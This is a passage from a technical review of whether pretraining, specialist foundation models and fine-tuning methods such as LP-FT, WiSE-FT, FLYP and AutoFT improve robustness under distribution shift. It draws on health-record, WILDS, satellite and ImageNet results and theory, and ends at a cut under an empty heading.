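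The HELOC shift may be more than a label shift (a change in how many people repay), which is what Loza and colleagues call it. AUC compares borrowers who repay with borrowers who don't, so a change in their numbers alone should leave it about the same. If the AUC loss on HELOC is real, the borrowers within each group must differ too.

All nine models were foundation models, and the study did not compare them with models trained only on each dataset. It therefore can't show whether pretraining reduced the loss, only that pretraining did not remove it.

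### Patient records in later years

A model that predicts outcomes from patient records can become outdated as hospitals' treatments, patients and record systems change. In October 2015, US hospitals switched to a new version of the standard diagnosis codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that prediction performance, which had been declining slowly, dropped sharply after the switch.

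Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) found some of the best evidence that pretraining can reduce such losses. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, they pretrained a network on records from Stanford's hospitals. Each patient's history was represented as a series of days, each with codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. The network learned to predict the next day's codes, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. They then froze the network, used it to turn each patient's history into 800 numbers, and trained a logistic regression on those numbers for each of four prediction tasks.

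The baseline was a logistic regression on simpler features, which recorded whether each code had appeared in the past day, week, month or earlier. Guo and colleagues trained both models to make the predictions using admissions from 2009–2012, then tested them on patients admitted up to 2021. The table gives the drop in AUC for the three predictions where they report a clear difference.

| Prediction | Later years | Loss with pretraining | Loss with simple features |
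|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay of seven days or more | average of later periods | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The pretrained model predicted long stays and intensive care more accurately than the baseline from the start, and its accuracy also fell less over time. On readmission, its accuracy fell more than the baseline's. Accuracy on the fourth prediction, death in the hospital, had shown no clear decline over the years even with simple features, so pretraining had little loss to prevent, though the pretrained model was more accurate there too. The results were similar with boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression.

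To check whether these gains came from a better network design rather than pretraining, Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of network from scratch on each prediction task. The pretrained version did as well or better in nearly every comparison. The exceptions were in calibration, meaning how closely predicted risks match actual rates, for long stays and deaths in 2017–2021. Calibration matters to a doctor who acts on a predicted risk of 20%, since a model can rank patients well by risk and still predict the wrong number of deaths.

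Performance also improved as the pretraining data grew from 36,000 patients to 1.8 million. But the smallest set ended in 2012, while the largest ran to 2019, much closer to the test years of 2020 and 2021. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement. Adding only older records would probably have helped less.

Algorithms designed for distribution shifts had done less well on such data. Guo and colleagues cite several studies that found little or no success with them, including their own *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. That makes the gains from pretraining more impressive, but those gains come from one medical center and one pretrained model. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* lists robustness over time among the reported benefits of health-record models, but that statement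 is in its introduction and is based on earlier studies.

The network was also much smaller than web-scale models, with at most 42 million parameters. Its advantage was that its training data came from the same kind of records and the same hospitals as the task.

### Specialist pretraining against well-tuned ordinary models

When web data are too unlike the task, researchers can pretrain on specialist data instead, but results for pathology slides and satellite images were mixed. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* that part of the apparent benefit of specialist pretraining comes from comparisons with weak models. Many papers on new specialist models compare them only with other specialist models or with ordinary networks that haven't been carefully tuned.

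Xu and colleagues studied genomics, satellite imaging and time series such as electricity use or weather. For genomics and satellite imaging, they started from standard convolutional networks. An automatic search then chose how wide a stretch of the input each layer's filters cover and how far apart they sample it. A second search set the training options. The whole process used only data from the task itself.

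For time series, they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old. It predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the previous p values:

x_t = c + a_1·x_(t−1) + a_2·x_(t−2) + … + a_p·x_(t−p).

Common software uses about five previous values by default. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, which gives a model with up to 513 parameters (512 weights and a constant), while the best specialist models have millions.

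| Field | Measure | Best specialist model | Tuned model without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | average score, higher is better | 0.725 | 0.761 |
| Satellite imaging | average score, higher is better | 78.80 | 77.85 |
| Time series | average error, lower is better | 0.538 | 0.551 |

The model without pretraining beat the pretrained models in genomics and came close in the other two fields, and much of this was due to tuning. On satellite images, a standard wide ResNet scored 73.97, almost five points behind the best specialist model, and the tuning search closed most of that gap. A comparison with only the standard network would have made the whole gap look like a benefit of pretraining.

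More pretraining data did not reliably help. In genomics, two models pretrained on 20.5 trillion base pairs of DNA scored 0.625 and 0.656, while the best specialist model was trained on only 35 billion. On satellite images, larger versions of the same model did consistently better, so they probably benefited somewhat from pretraining.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the specialist satellite models. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned those models themselves and, on older benchmarks, got consistently lower scores than the original papers had reported. They also fitted the structure of the ordinary networks to each task, but not that of the specialist models. In genomics, the ordinary networks won largely because of one group of tasks, on chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA.

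Xu and colleagues tested the claim, common among supporters of foundation models, that pretraining matters most when labels are scarce. They gave each model only 20% of the training data. The tuned models remained competitive, but one specialist model beat them in satellite imaging, one in time series and two in genomics. Marsocci and colleagues found similar results for Earth-observation models with few labels.

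None of these benchmarks was designed to test performance on a new hospital, region or batch. A specialist model that only matches an ordinary network on familiar data could still lose less performance under a shift, as the pretrained health-record model did on long stays and intensive care. A fair test would have to include the same well-tuned competitors, because better tuning might also reduce the loss for a network without pretraining.

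## Do larger models or better fine-tuning close the remaining gap?

Many of the disappointing results for web-scale pretraining, including the finding that CLIP stays on the ImageNet line at new camera traps, come from models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Fine-tuning may have destroyed robust features that these models learned in pretraining. If so, gentler fine-tuning should recover much of the missing robustness without new data.

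On ImageNet, there is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less robust to distribution shift. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tested a large CLIP model before and after fine-tuning it on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart, so a developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy would miss the loss.

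### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain the loss with a simple linear model. A matrix B turns an input x into k features, and a "head" v combines the features into a prediction, vᵀBx. Linear probing trains only v, while fine-tuning trains both v and B, usually starting v at random values or zero.

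For training inputs X with correct outputs Y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

∇_B L = 2v · (XBᵀv − Y)ᵀ · X.

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0 and training leaves the features Bu exactly as they were. The damage then happens in four steps:

1. The new head is wrong at first, so the training error is large.
2. Training reduces the error by changing the head and the features together, but the features change only in directions that the training inputs cover.
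3. The head ends up at a value that suits the changed features.
4. A shifted input that points in a new direction still has its old features, and the head no longer fits them.

An invented example with two input numbers shows the effect. Say that the correct output is 15x₁ + 15x₂ and that pretraining has found the feature 4x₁ + 4x₂, so the correct head is 3.75. In all the training examples, x₂ is zero. A linear probe learns the head 3.75 and is right everywhere. Fine-tuning starts with a head of 0 and changes both the head and the feature's weight on x₁. If the training steps are very small, the square of that weight minus the square of the head stays at its starting value, 4² − 0² = 16. Training stops when the two multiply to 15, which happens at a weight of 5 and a head of 3. The result is

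3 · (5x₁ + 4x₂) = 15x₁ + 12x₂.

The model fits the training data exactly, but its predictions are 20% too low for anything that depends on x₂. If fine-tuning had started with the probe's head of 3.75, the training error would already have been zero and the model would not have changed.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version, a lower bound on the mean squared error on shifted data:

√L_OOD ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

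Here w denotes the correct weights, φ measures how far the initial head is from the correct one, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data, and σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The bound holds at every moment of fine-tuning, so early stopping doesn't remove the problem. But when ε is large, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. The argument therefore applies only when the pretrained features are good, and much of the disagreement is about whether CLIP has good features for tissue slides or satellite images.

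Experiments on ten shifts, most of them variants of standard photo collections, largely supported the theory. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar data (85.1% against 82.9%) and less accurate on shifted data (59.3% against 66.2%). Fine-tuning was more accurate under shift only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose images closely resemble the originals. In one dataset of animal photos, fine-tuning also moved the features of familiar images farther than those of shifted images, as the theory predicts, but only about an eighth farther.

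### The remedies

The theory suggests an easy fix called *LP-FT*, which trains a linear probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network from there, so the head starts out nearly right. In Kumar and colleagues' ten tests, LP-FT averaged 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either method alone. One test used FMoW images from North America for training and images from Africa and Europe as the shifted data. LP-FT scored 36.8% on the shifted images, compared with 32.0% for fine-tuning and 36.6% for a linear probe.

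Wortsman and colleagues' method, *WiSE-FT*, fine-tunes CLIP as usual and then averages the new weights with the original ones:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_zero-shot + α · θ_fine-tuned.

Averaging works here because fine-tuning started from the original weights and didn't move far from them, whereas averaging two separately trained networks normally gives a useless one. With α = 0.5, the averaged large CLIP model reached 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, higher than either of the models averaged. *Model soups* (2022) extends the idea to many fine-tuned copies of one model. A "greedy" procedure chose five to average from 72 copies trained with different settings.

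Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, keep CLIP's original training task instead. Their method, *FLYP*, turns each label into a caption and goes on training CLIP to match images with captions. If f_i and g_i are the normalized features of image i and its caption, the loss adds up

−log [ exp(f_i·g_i) / Σ_j exp(f_i·g_j) ]

over a batch of images, plus the same expression with images and captions swapped. Why this helps is unclear. A batch often contains two images with the same label, and the loss then pushes an image away from a correct caption. Removing this apparent flaw lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on PatchCamelyon.

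The choice of optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, can matter even more. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, compared two common optimizers, SGD and AdamW. They found that in many recent networks the first layer has much larger gradients than the rest. SGD uses one learning rate for all layers, so it changes the first layer too much. AdamW rescales each update and largely avoids this. Freezing the first layer (leaving it unchanged) made SGD as good as AdamW, even though that layer holds less than 1% of the weights in CLIP's networks. Across seven pretrained networks and five datasets, average accuracy under shift was 72.0% with plain SGD, 76.0% with AdamW and 76.7% with SGD and a frozen first layer.

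*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses an automated search to choose how to fine-tune a model. The search sets the weights of nine loss terms, including ordinary classification loss, FLYP's matching loss and distance from the pretrained weights, along with the learning rate and a few other settings. On the WILDS datasets, it tried 500 combinations in very short training runs and kept the one that did best on 1,000 labeled validation examples from domains found in neither the training nor the test set. A full fine-tuning run then used that combination.

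### The same CLIP model, fine-tuned six ways

Goyal et al. and Choi et al. tested many of these methods on the same mid-sized CLIP model, so their results are fairly comparable. The table shows macro F1 for iWildCam and worst-region accuracy in later years for FMoW.

| Method | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | iWildCam gap | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | −2.3 | 18.7 |
| Linear probe | 44.5 | 31.1 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
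| Fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 13.1 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 49.7 | 34.7 | 15.0 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 16.6 | 41.3 |
| AutoFT | 51.0 | 38.3 | 12.7 | 42.3 |

On iWildCam and FMoW, a linear probe on CLIP's features scored 3.9 and 8.7 points lower under shift than ordinary fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had ruined good features, the probe should have scored higher, as it did on the ImageNet variants (57.2% against 54.8%). CLIP's features apparently needed changing for these two tasks, and changing them helped more than it hurt, even at new cameras and in later years. The objection that fine-tuning ruins good features is therefore much weaker here than for ImageNet.

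LP-FT and FLYP raised iWildCam scores mainly at familiar cameras, so the gap widened. AutoFT scored 3.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning at new cameras, but this seems to be only because its search for a loss function used validation photos from other cameras. When Choi and colleagues ran the same search with photos from familiar cameras, the model scored 52.3 ID and 35.8 OOD, almost the same as FLYP. Even 200 validation photos from other cameras were enough for a score of 37.2. A loss function found on FMoW and reused on iWildCam scored only 35.5, so these results don't provide a general method that another project could copy.

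WiSE-FT provides better support for the objection. Wortsman and colleagues report that, with a larger CLIP model and α = 0.5, it scored 6.2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning under shift on iWildCam and 3.5 points higher on FMoW, while scores on familiar data fell by at most 0.3 points. So ordinary fine-tuning did lose some robustness there. It is odd that mixing in the original model helps so much when that model alone scores below 30% on both datasets. The averaging may partly undo what the network memorized about particular cameras.

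The gain also depends on how one chooses α. Goyal and colleagues picked the mixture that did best on validation data resembling the training data, and on iWildCam averaging then did not improve an ordinarily fine-tuned model. A project with no labeled photos from other cameras would do better to fix α at 0.5, as Wortsman and colleagues recommend.

### From the first baselines to the best scores

The next table shows scores on the three datasets, from the original WILDS baselines to the highest in these papers. ViT-L is a large vision transformer, and "336" marks a version with larger input images. The last two columns show the rise in OOD score since the baseline and the change in the ID-OOD gap.

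| Dataset and OOD metric | Network | Method | ID | OOD | OOD gain | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | ResNet-50 | WILDS baseline | 47.0 | 31.0 | | |
| | PNASNet | ordinary training | 52.8 | 38.5 | +7.5 | −1.7 |
| | ViT-L | ordinary training | 55.8 | 41.4 | +10.4 | −1.6 |
| | CLIP ViT-L | model soup | 57.6 | 43.3 | +12.3 | −1.7 |
| | CLIP ViT-L, 336 | FLYP, averaged weights | 59.9 | 46.0 | +15.0 | −2.1 |
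| | CLIP ViT-L, 336 | AutoFT, averaged weights | 63.5 | 52.0 | +21.0 | −4.5 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | DenseNet-121 | WILDS baseline | 93.2 | 70.3 | | |
| | CLIP ViT-L | plain SGD | 99.4 | 83.2 | +12.9 | −6.7 |
| | ResNet-50, ImageNet-21k | SGD, first layers frozen | 99.4 | 95.6 | +25.3 | −19.1 |
| | CLIP ViT-L | SGD, first layer frozen | 99.6 | 96.5 | +26.2 | −19.8 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | DenseNet-121 | WILDS baseline | 59.7 (average) | 32.3 | | |
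| | CLIP ViT-L | model soup | – | 47.6 | +15.3 | – |
| | CLIP ViT-L | SGD, first layer frozen | 74.5 (average) | 49.9 | +17.6 | – |
| | CLIP ViT-L, 336 | AutoFT, averaged weights | – | 51.8 | +19.5 | – |

The newer iWildCam scores and the FMoW scores for the soup and AutoFT come from Goyal and colleagues and from Choi and colleagues. The other new scores come from Kumar, Shen and colleagues, who describe their shifted FMoW images as being from Africa in 2017. AutoFT's scores were records when Choi and colleagues published them in January 2024, but later work may have surpassed them.

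On iWildCam, the OOD score rose by 21 points and the gap shrank by 4.5, so most of the gain at new cameras was matched at familiar ones. The gap can also shrink simply because scores are higher. A straight line through the PNASNet and model-soup scores on the probit scale helps check for this. It predicts scores at new cameras of 45.7 for FLYP and 49.5 for AutoFT. FLYP scored 46.0, almost on the line, while AutoFT scored 52.0, which is 2.5 points above it. A line through two noisy points is a rough guide, but it suggests that FLYP improved accuracy in general and that AutoFT, which used validation photos from other cameras, also improved robustness a little.

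The 21-point gain would still be useful to someone running a wildlife survey, whatever its source. The best model now scores higher on images from new cameras than the 2020 baseline did on images from cameras it had trained on.

Camelyon17 is the clear success, with the gap falling from 22.9 points to about 3. Kumar, Shen and colleagues tuned their models on familiar hospitals only. When the baseline's developers did the same, its gap was even larger, at 32.9 points. Fine-tuning accounts for much of the improvement. With CLIP ViT-L, freezing less than 1% of the weights during fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13.3 points at the new hospital but only 0.2 points at the familiar ones.

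Web-scale data account for much less of it. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet-21k came within a point of the best model in the table, a CLIP model, and reached 90.4% even with plain SGD. Most of these results come from single training runs, and runs on this dataset vary a lot, so the order of the top models means little. But several networks without web-scale pretraining scored around 95%, and luck is unlikely to explain all of those scores.

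The table gives no gap for FMoW because papers usually report average accuracy for the years covered by the training data and worst-region accuracy for later years. Subtracting one from the other would count differences between regions as part of the drop in accuracy over time.

Choi and colleagues' comparison with earlier FMoW records also gives each model a score labeled ID, which is probably average accuracy on the *later* images. One sign of this is that it lists a model with a frozen first layer at 68.3%, while Kumar, Shen and colleagues measured 74.5% in the familiar years for a very similar model. If this reading is right, average accuracy on later images rose from 53.0% for the WILDS baseline to 72.1% for AutoFT, and worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3% to 51.8%, so the worst region stayed about 20 points behind the average.

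### Larger networks or more data?

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in several ways at once, but Kumar, Shen and colleagues' experiments allow two useful comparisons, both with AdamW as the optimizer.

| Network | Pretraining data | FMoW ID | FMoW Africa, OOD | Camelyon17 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 66.4 | 35.9 | 87.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP's web data | 70.1 | 40.7 | 95.7 |
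| ViT-L/14 | CLIP's web data | 74.5 | 48.3 | 95.9 |

With the same network design, CLIP pretraining gave accuracy 4.8 points higher in Africa than ImageNet-21k pretraining did. It also gave accuracy 3.7 points higher on years covered by the training data, so much of the gain in Africa looks like a general improvement. CLIP's 7.8-point lead on Camelyon17 is less certain, because it shrank to 0.6 points (94.3% against 93.7%) when networks of the same size were fine-tuned using SGD with the first layer frozen.

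Moving to the larger CLIP network added another 7.6 points on satellite images from Africa, but only 4.4 on images from years seen in training. This is some of the best evidence that size itself helps under a real shift, although the larger network also cuts images into smaller patches, which could matter for small buildings. The larger network's advantage also depends on the fine-tuning method. With plain SGD, it scored 83.2% on Camelyon17, while the smaller one scored 86.8%.

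Much larger comparisons also favor pretraining and scale. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods from five categories on synthetic and real-world datasets. Pretraining and data augmentation gave large gains over ordinary training in many cases, which contradicted an influential earlier finding that no method reliably beat ordinary training. But the best method varied across datasets and shifts, so a method that worked on one shift may not work on another.

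*An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) evaluates 100 pretrained models on five shifted datasets, using over 120,000 GPU hours. The models differed in augmentation, training method and pretraining data, which ranged from ImageNet to Google's 300 million images. Larger models and models pretrained on more data consistently did better on shifted data, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Choosing the best pretrained model raised out-of-distribution accuracy by up to 22.7%, while the paper puts the gains from better learning algorithms on a standard benchmark at up to 2%.

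That comparison is a strong reason to choose the pretrained model carefully before trying clever algorithms. But the 22.7% is the maximum gain in OOD accuracy, and it doesn't measure how much the same choice raised accuracy on familiar data. Larger models could therefore be better everywhere and still lose nearly as much under a shift, as most of the iWildCam models do.

### Skipping fine-tuning altogether

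A zero-shot model isn't fine-tuned, so it can't lose robustness that way. On iWildCam, the mid-sized zero-shot CLIP model has no ID-OOD gap, since every camera is new to it, and it scores slightly higher on the photos from "new" cameras. This suggests that those photos are not much harder than the ones from the training cameras, and that the usual gap on iWildCam comes mostly from the shift. But the model's macro F1 is 11, which is too low to be of much use to an ecologist. Plain fine-tuning triples that score, with an ID-OOD gap of 13 points.

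The same CLIP model gets 56.5% zero-shot on PatchCamelyon, where guessing would get 50%, and 18.7% in the worst region of FMoW. These scores are far too low for practical use, even if they drop little under distribution shift.

Better web data could raise that level. *DataComp* (2023) lets researchers test this by selecting training sets from a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They train CLIP models on these sets with fixed code, at compute scales spanning four orders of magnitude, and test them on 38 datasets. The best selection produced a model with 79.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 3.7 percentage points more than OpenAI's CLIP with the same network and compute. The choice of web data therefore matters a lot even with the same compute, but the gain may not be similar for camera traps or tumors, where progress on ImageNet is often a poor guide.

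Multimodal chat models, which accept images and text and answer in words, are another way to avoid fine-tuning. *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023) tests OpenAI's GPT-4V zero-shot and compares it with CLIP, LLaVA and Google's Gemini. The study also altered images on which GPT-4V had done well, and tried adding a few solved examples to the prompt to help GPT-4V adapt.

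The study is now mostly of historical interest because far stronger models have replaced GPT-4V, but one of its difficulties remains. The researchers could not check the model's pretraining data, so they treated good performance as a sign that the images resembled those data. When the training data are secret, nobody outside the company can tell whether a model scores well on a public dataset such as Camelyon17 because it copes with new hospitals or because it has seen the slides.

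### When labels are scarce

Many people would use a pretrained model because they have few labels. For example, a small hospital might have a pathologist label a few dozen patches, while Camelyon17 has hundreds of thousands.

Pretraining makes very small training sets usable, but accuracy is modest. On PatchCamelyon, Goyal and colleagues' FLYP model reached 66.9% with four examples per class and 76.4% with 32, compared with 90.3% with the full training set. Choi and colleagues got 79.5% with 32 examples. With four, results varied by several points depending on which examples were used. These scores measure how well CLIP learns the task, but not how much accuracy it loses at a new hospital.

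*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) compares how well pretrained models and robustness methods handle distribution shift with different amounts of labeled data. No single pretrained model was the most robust across datasets when labels were few. Methods that improved robustness with the full training set sometimes failed to do so with less data. One of the methods, WiSE-FT, averages a fine-tuned model with a zero-shot classifier. Unlike CLIP, models pretrained only on images have no zero-shot classifier, so the researchers trained a linear probe to use instead. With few labels, that probe may itself be poor.

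A team with little labeled data has the most to gain from a robust pretrained model, but it can't rely on published results with full training sets to choose a model or method. It can also hardly spare 1,000 labeled examples from other sites for a search like AutoFT's.

### Unlabeled data from the new places

Unlabeled images are much cheaper than labeled ones. Ecologists have huge archives of unsorted photos, and hospitals have slides that no pathologist has annotated. These images could be more useful than a larger web collection because they come from the right cameras and laboratories.

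Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* by adding 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight datasets, making them 3 to 13 times larger. For Camelyon17, they added about 600,000 patches from the test hospital, separate from the labeled test patches, and 2.4 million from the other four hospitals. For iWildCam, they added 819,120 photos from 3,215 cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test set.

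The methods tested fall into three groups. The first penalizes differences between a model's features for labeled and unlabeled data. In the second, self-training, a model labels the unlabeled examples and then trains on those labels. The third uses self-supervised pretraining on the unlabeled data, followed by fine-tuning, which is a small, specialized version of the pretraining behind foundation models.

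Many of the methods did no better than ordinary training on the labeled data alone, and the only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. The successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation, which is harder to apply to molecules and text because it is less obvious how to change an example without changing its label. On the text datasets, further pretraining of the language model on unlabeled reviews and comments did not help, although it had helped in earlier work on other texts. Self-training doesn't carry over easily to tasks such as estimating wealth, where the output is a number instead of a class.

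The unlabeled images for Camelyon17 and FMoW also came directly from the test hospital and the test years, which fits Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model. But PovertyMap and GlobalWheat had unlabeled images from their test domains too, and showed no clear gain. On iWildCam, hundreds of thousands of camera-trap photos from thousands of other places brought no clear improvement either. The methods and networks were modest by later standards, so better use of the same photos might still help. Even so, these results make it harder to believe that collecting more images would be enough to remove the remaining loss at new cameras.

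## Why does pretraining fix some shifts and not others?

Pretrained models did well on images from the new hospital in Camelyon17 and gained robustness on images from new camera traps, but ImageNet pretraining added no robustness on later satellite images. One explanation is that models fail under distribution shift for different reasons, and pretraining addresses only some of them.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proposes the rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to kinds of input missing from its task data but doesn't correct biases in that data. If all the training photos show cats and dogs by day, a model may fail on photos taken at night. If 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model may learn to rely on the setting and call an outdoor cat a dog, even though some of its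 training photos showed outdoor cats.

The change from day to night is an *out-of-support* shift because the shifted data contain inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution. A change in how often cats are outdoors is an *in-support* shift because every photo in the shifted data could have appeared in training. If the rule is right, pretraining can add effective robustness only under out-of-support shifts.

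### A theorem about initial weights

The theoretical argument uses logistic regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of w·x, where w is its list of weights. Training starts from initial weights w_init, which are either random or the result of pretraining, and uses gradient descent to minimize

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y·w·x))

over the task's training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. All training inputs lie in a subspace W with fewer than d dimensions, so the task data lack some kinds of variation entirely. The loss also has a minimum, which rules out data that some set of weights classifies perfectly. Theorem 4.1 then states that, with a suitable learning rate, the weights converge to

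ŵ = w* + proj_W⊥(w_init).

The first part, w*, lies in W and depends only on the task data. The second is the component of the initial weights perpendicular to W.

The proof rests on the gradient, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs:

∇L(w) = −Σ y·x / (1 + e^(y·w·x)).

Every training input lies in the subspace W, so every update does too, and the component of the initial weights perpendicular to W never changes. Within W, the loss has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. Pretraining therefore affects the final weights only through the component perpendicular to W.

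An invented example in two dimensions shows both effects. In the task data, feature 1 is always +1 or −1 and matches the label about 88% of the time, while feature 2 is always 0. The loss is then lowest when feature 1 has a weight of 2. A model trained from scratch, with initial weights of (0, 0), ends at (2, 0). If pretraining instead supplies initial weights of (0, 1), the model ends at (2, 1).

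| Input | Correct label | Score from scratch | Score with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 1) | +1 | −0.4, wrong | −0.4 + 1 = 0.6, right |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | −2, wrong | −2, wrong |

Pretraining corrects the error on the input (−0.2, 1), which is out-of-support because feature 2 never varied in training. The input (−1, 0) with label +1 is among the roughly 12% of cases where feature 1 predicts the wrong label. If such cases become common after deployment, both models will be wrong most of the time, and changing the initial weights would not help.

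Initial weights can also do harm. With initial weights of (0, −1) instead of (0, 1), the pretrained model would misclassify the input (0.2, 1), whose label is +1, while the model trained from scratch gets it right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a real case from Salman and colleagues, who pretrained a model on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned model stayed highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, while a model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not.

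### Tests on altered and natural photos

To test the rule on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways:

| Shift | Training images | Shifted images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a color tint specific to their class, half a random tint | all have a random tint | in-support |
| Label shift | half of the classes supply 20% of the images | the same classes supply 80% | in-support |
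| Unseen tint | no tint | random tint | out-of-support |
| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support |

A vision transformer trained from scratch on each training set provided the baseline line. After fine-tuning, two pretrained versions of the same kind of network, one of them CLIP, had substantial effective robustness on both out-of-support shifts but almost none on the in-support shifts. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning (LP-FT) did not help with the in-support shifts either.

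The one exception was when 90% of the training images had the tint specific to their class, where pretraining added some robustness. Images with a random tint were then so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, and pretraining may help a model learn more from those few examples. The boundary between the two types of shift is therefore gradual in practice.

For natural shifts, the team compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained from scratch. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, but the highest effective robustness any of them reached on ImageNetV2 was 1.80 points.

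Natural shifts usually mix familiar and new kinds of input, so the team split each shifted test set in two. A classifier estimated the probability that each image came from ImageNet rather than the shifted set, and images scoring below a threshold counted as out-of-support. On ImageNet-Sketch and on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, pretraining added far more robustness for out-of-support images than for in-support ones. Out-of-support images also tend to be harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but the difference remained substantial after the team reweighted them to match the in-support images in difficulty.

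In this comparison, only 162 of 50,889 sketches counted as in-support, so a model's accuracy on them has a standard error of up to four points. Averaging over 55 models doesn't remove that error, because all of them are tested on the same 162 sketches.

ImageNetV2 also complicates the rule. The classifier put 8,080 of the dataset's 10,000 images in the out-of-support group, yet pretraining added very little robustness on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that these images look much like ImageNet's, and that accuracy may drop because the images are harder, rather than because models extrapolate poorly.

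### Satellite images and 64 faces

If extrapolation and bias are separate problems, fixing both should work better than fixing either one alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, where a model must perform well on later years and in every region. They fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 to improve extrapolation to later years. To reduce regional bias, they used *deep feature reweighting*, which retrains only a network's last layer on data in which each region has equal weight.

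Each method added some effective robustness, and the combination added the most. Of the images that models trained from scratch usually got wrong, the two methods corrected largely different ones, and the combination corrected most of both sets. This is good evidence that the methods fix different errors, but weaker evidence that the errors come from regional bias. The last layer was retrained on validation images from outside the training years, so some of the benefit of retraining could come from newer labels.

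The gain from CLIP seems to conflict with Miller and colleagues' finding that ImageNet weights added no effective robustness on FMoW. The use of worst-region accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference, since Miller and colleagues found no gain by that metric either. The pretraining also differs. Miller and colleagues' CLIP models showed little effective robustness too, but they were linear probes, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. CLIP's ResNet-50 also differs somewhat from the standard one used for the baseline. Web-scale pretraining may therefore add some robustness on FMoW that ImageNet pretraining doesn't, but no experiment here isolates the effect of the data.

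Another test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and bias was the only problem. The task was to tell whether a person is blond. 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and do badly on blond men. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the full dataset had very little effective robustness compared with models trained from scratch.

The team then built tiny training sets without the shortcut. Each had 32 photos of women and 32 copies in which an image generator had changed only the hair color, from blond to brown or black or the reverse. Fine-tuned on these 64 images, the same CLIP model was accurate overall and much more robust. Models trained from scratch on edited photos were also robust but needed many more examples to reach a similar accuracy. The training photos showed no men, and the pretrained model extrapolated to men better than the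 models trained from scratch did.

This result is encouraging for projects that can get only a few careful labels, but it probably shows the method at its best. The team chose the training settings by testing them on 32 such sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images, which a project with only 64 labels could not do. Hair is also very common in web photos. Tumor tissue is not, and CLIP's accuracy on it stayed modest with as few labels.

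### What the linear theorem leaves out

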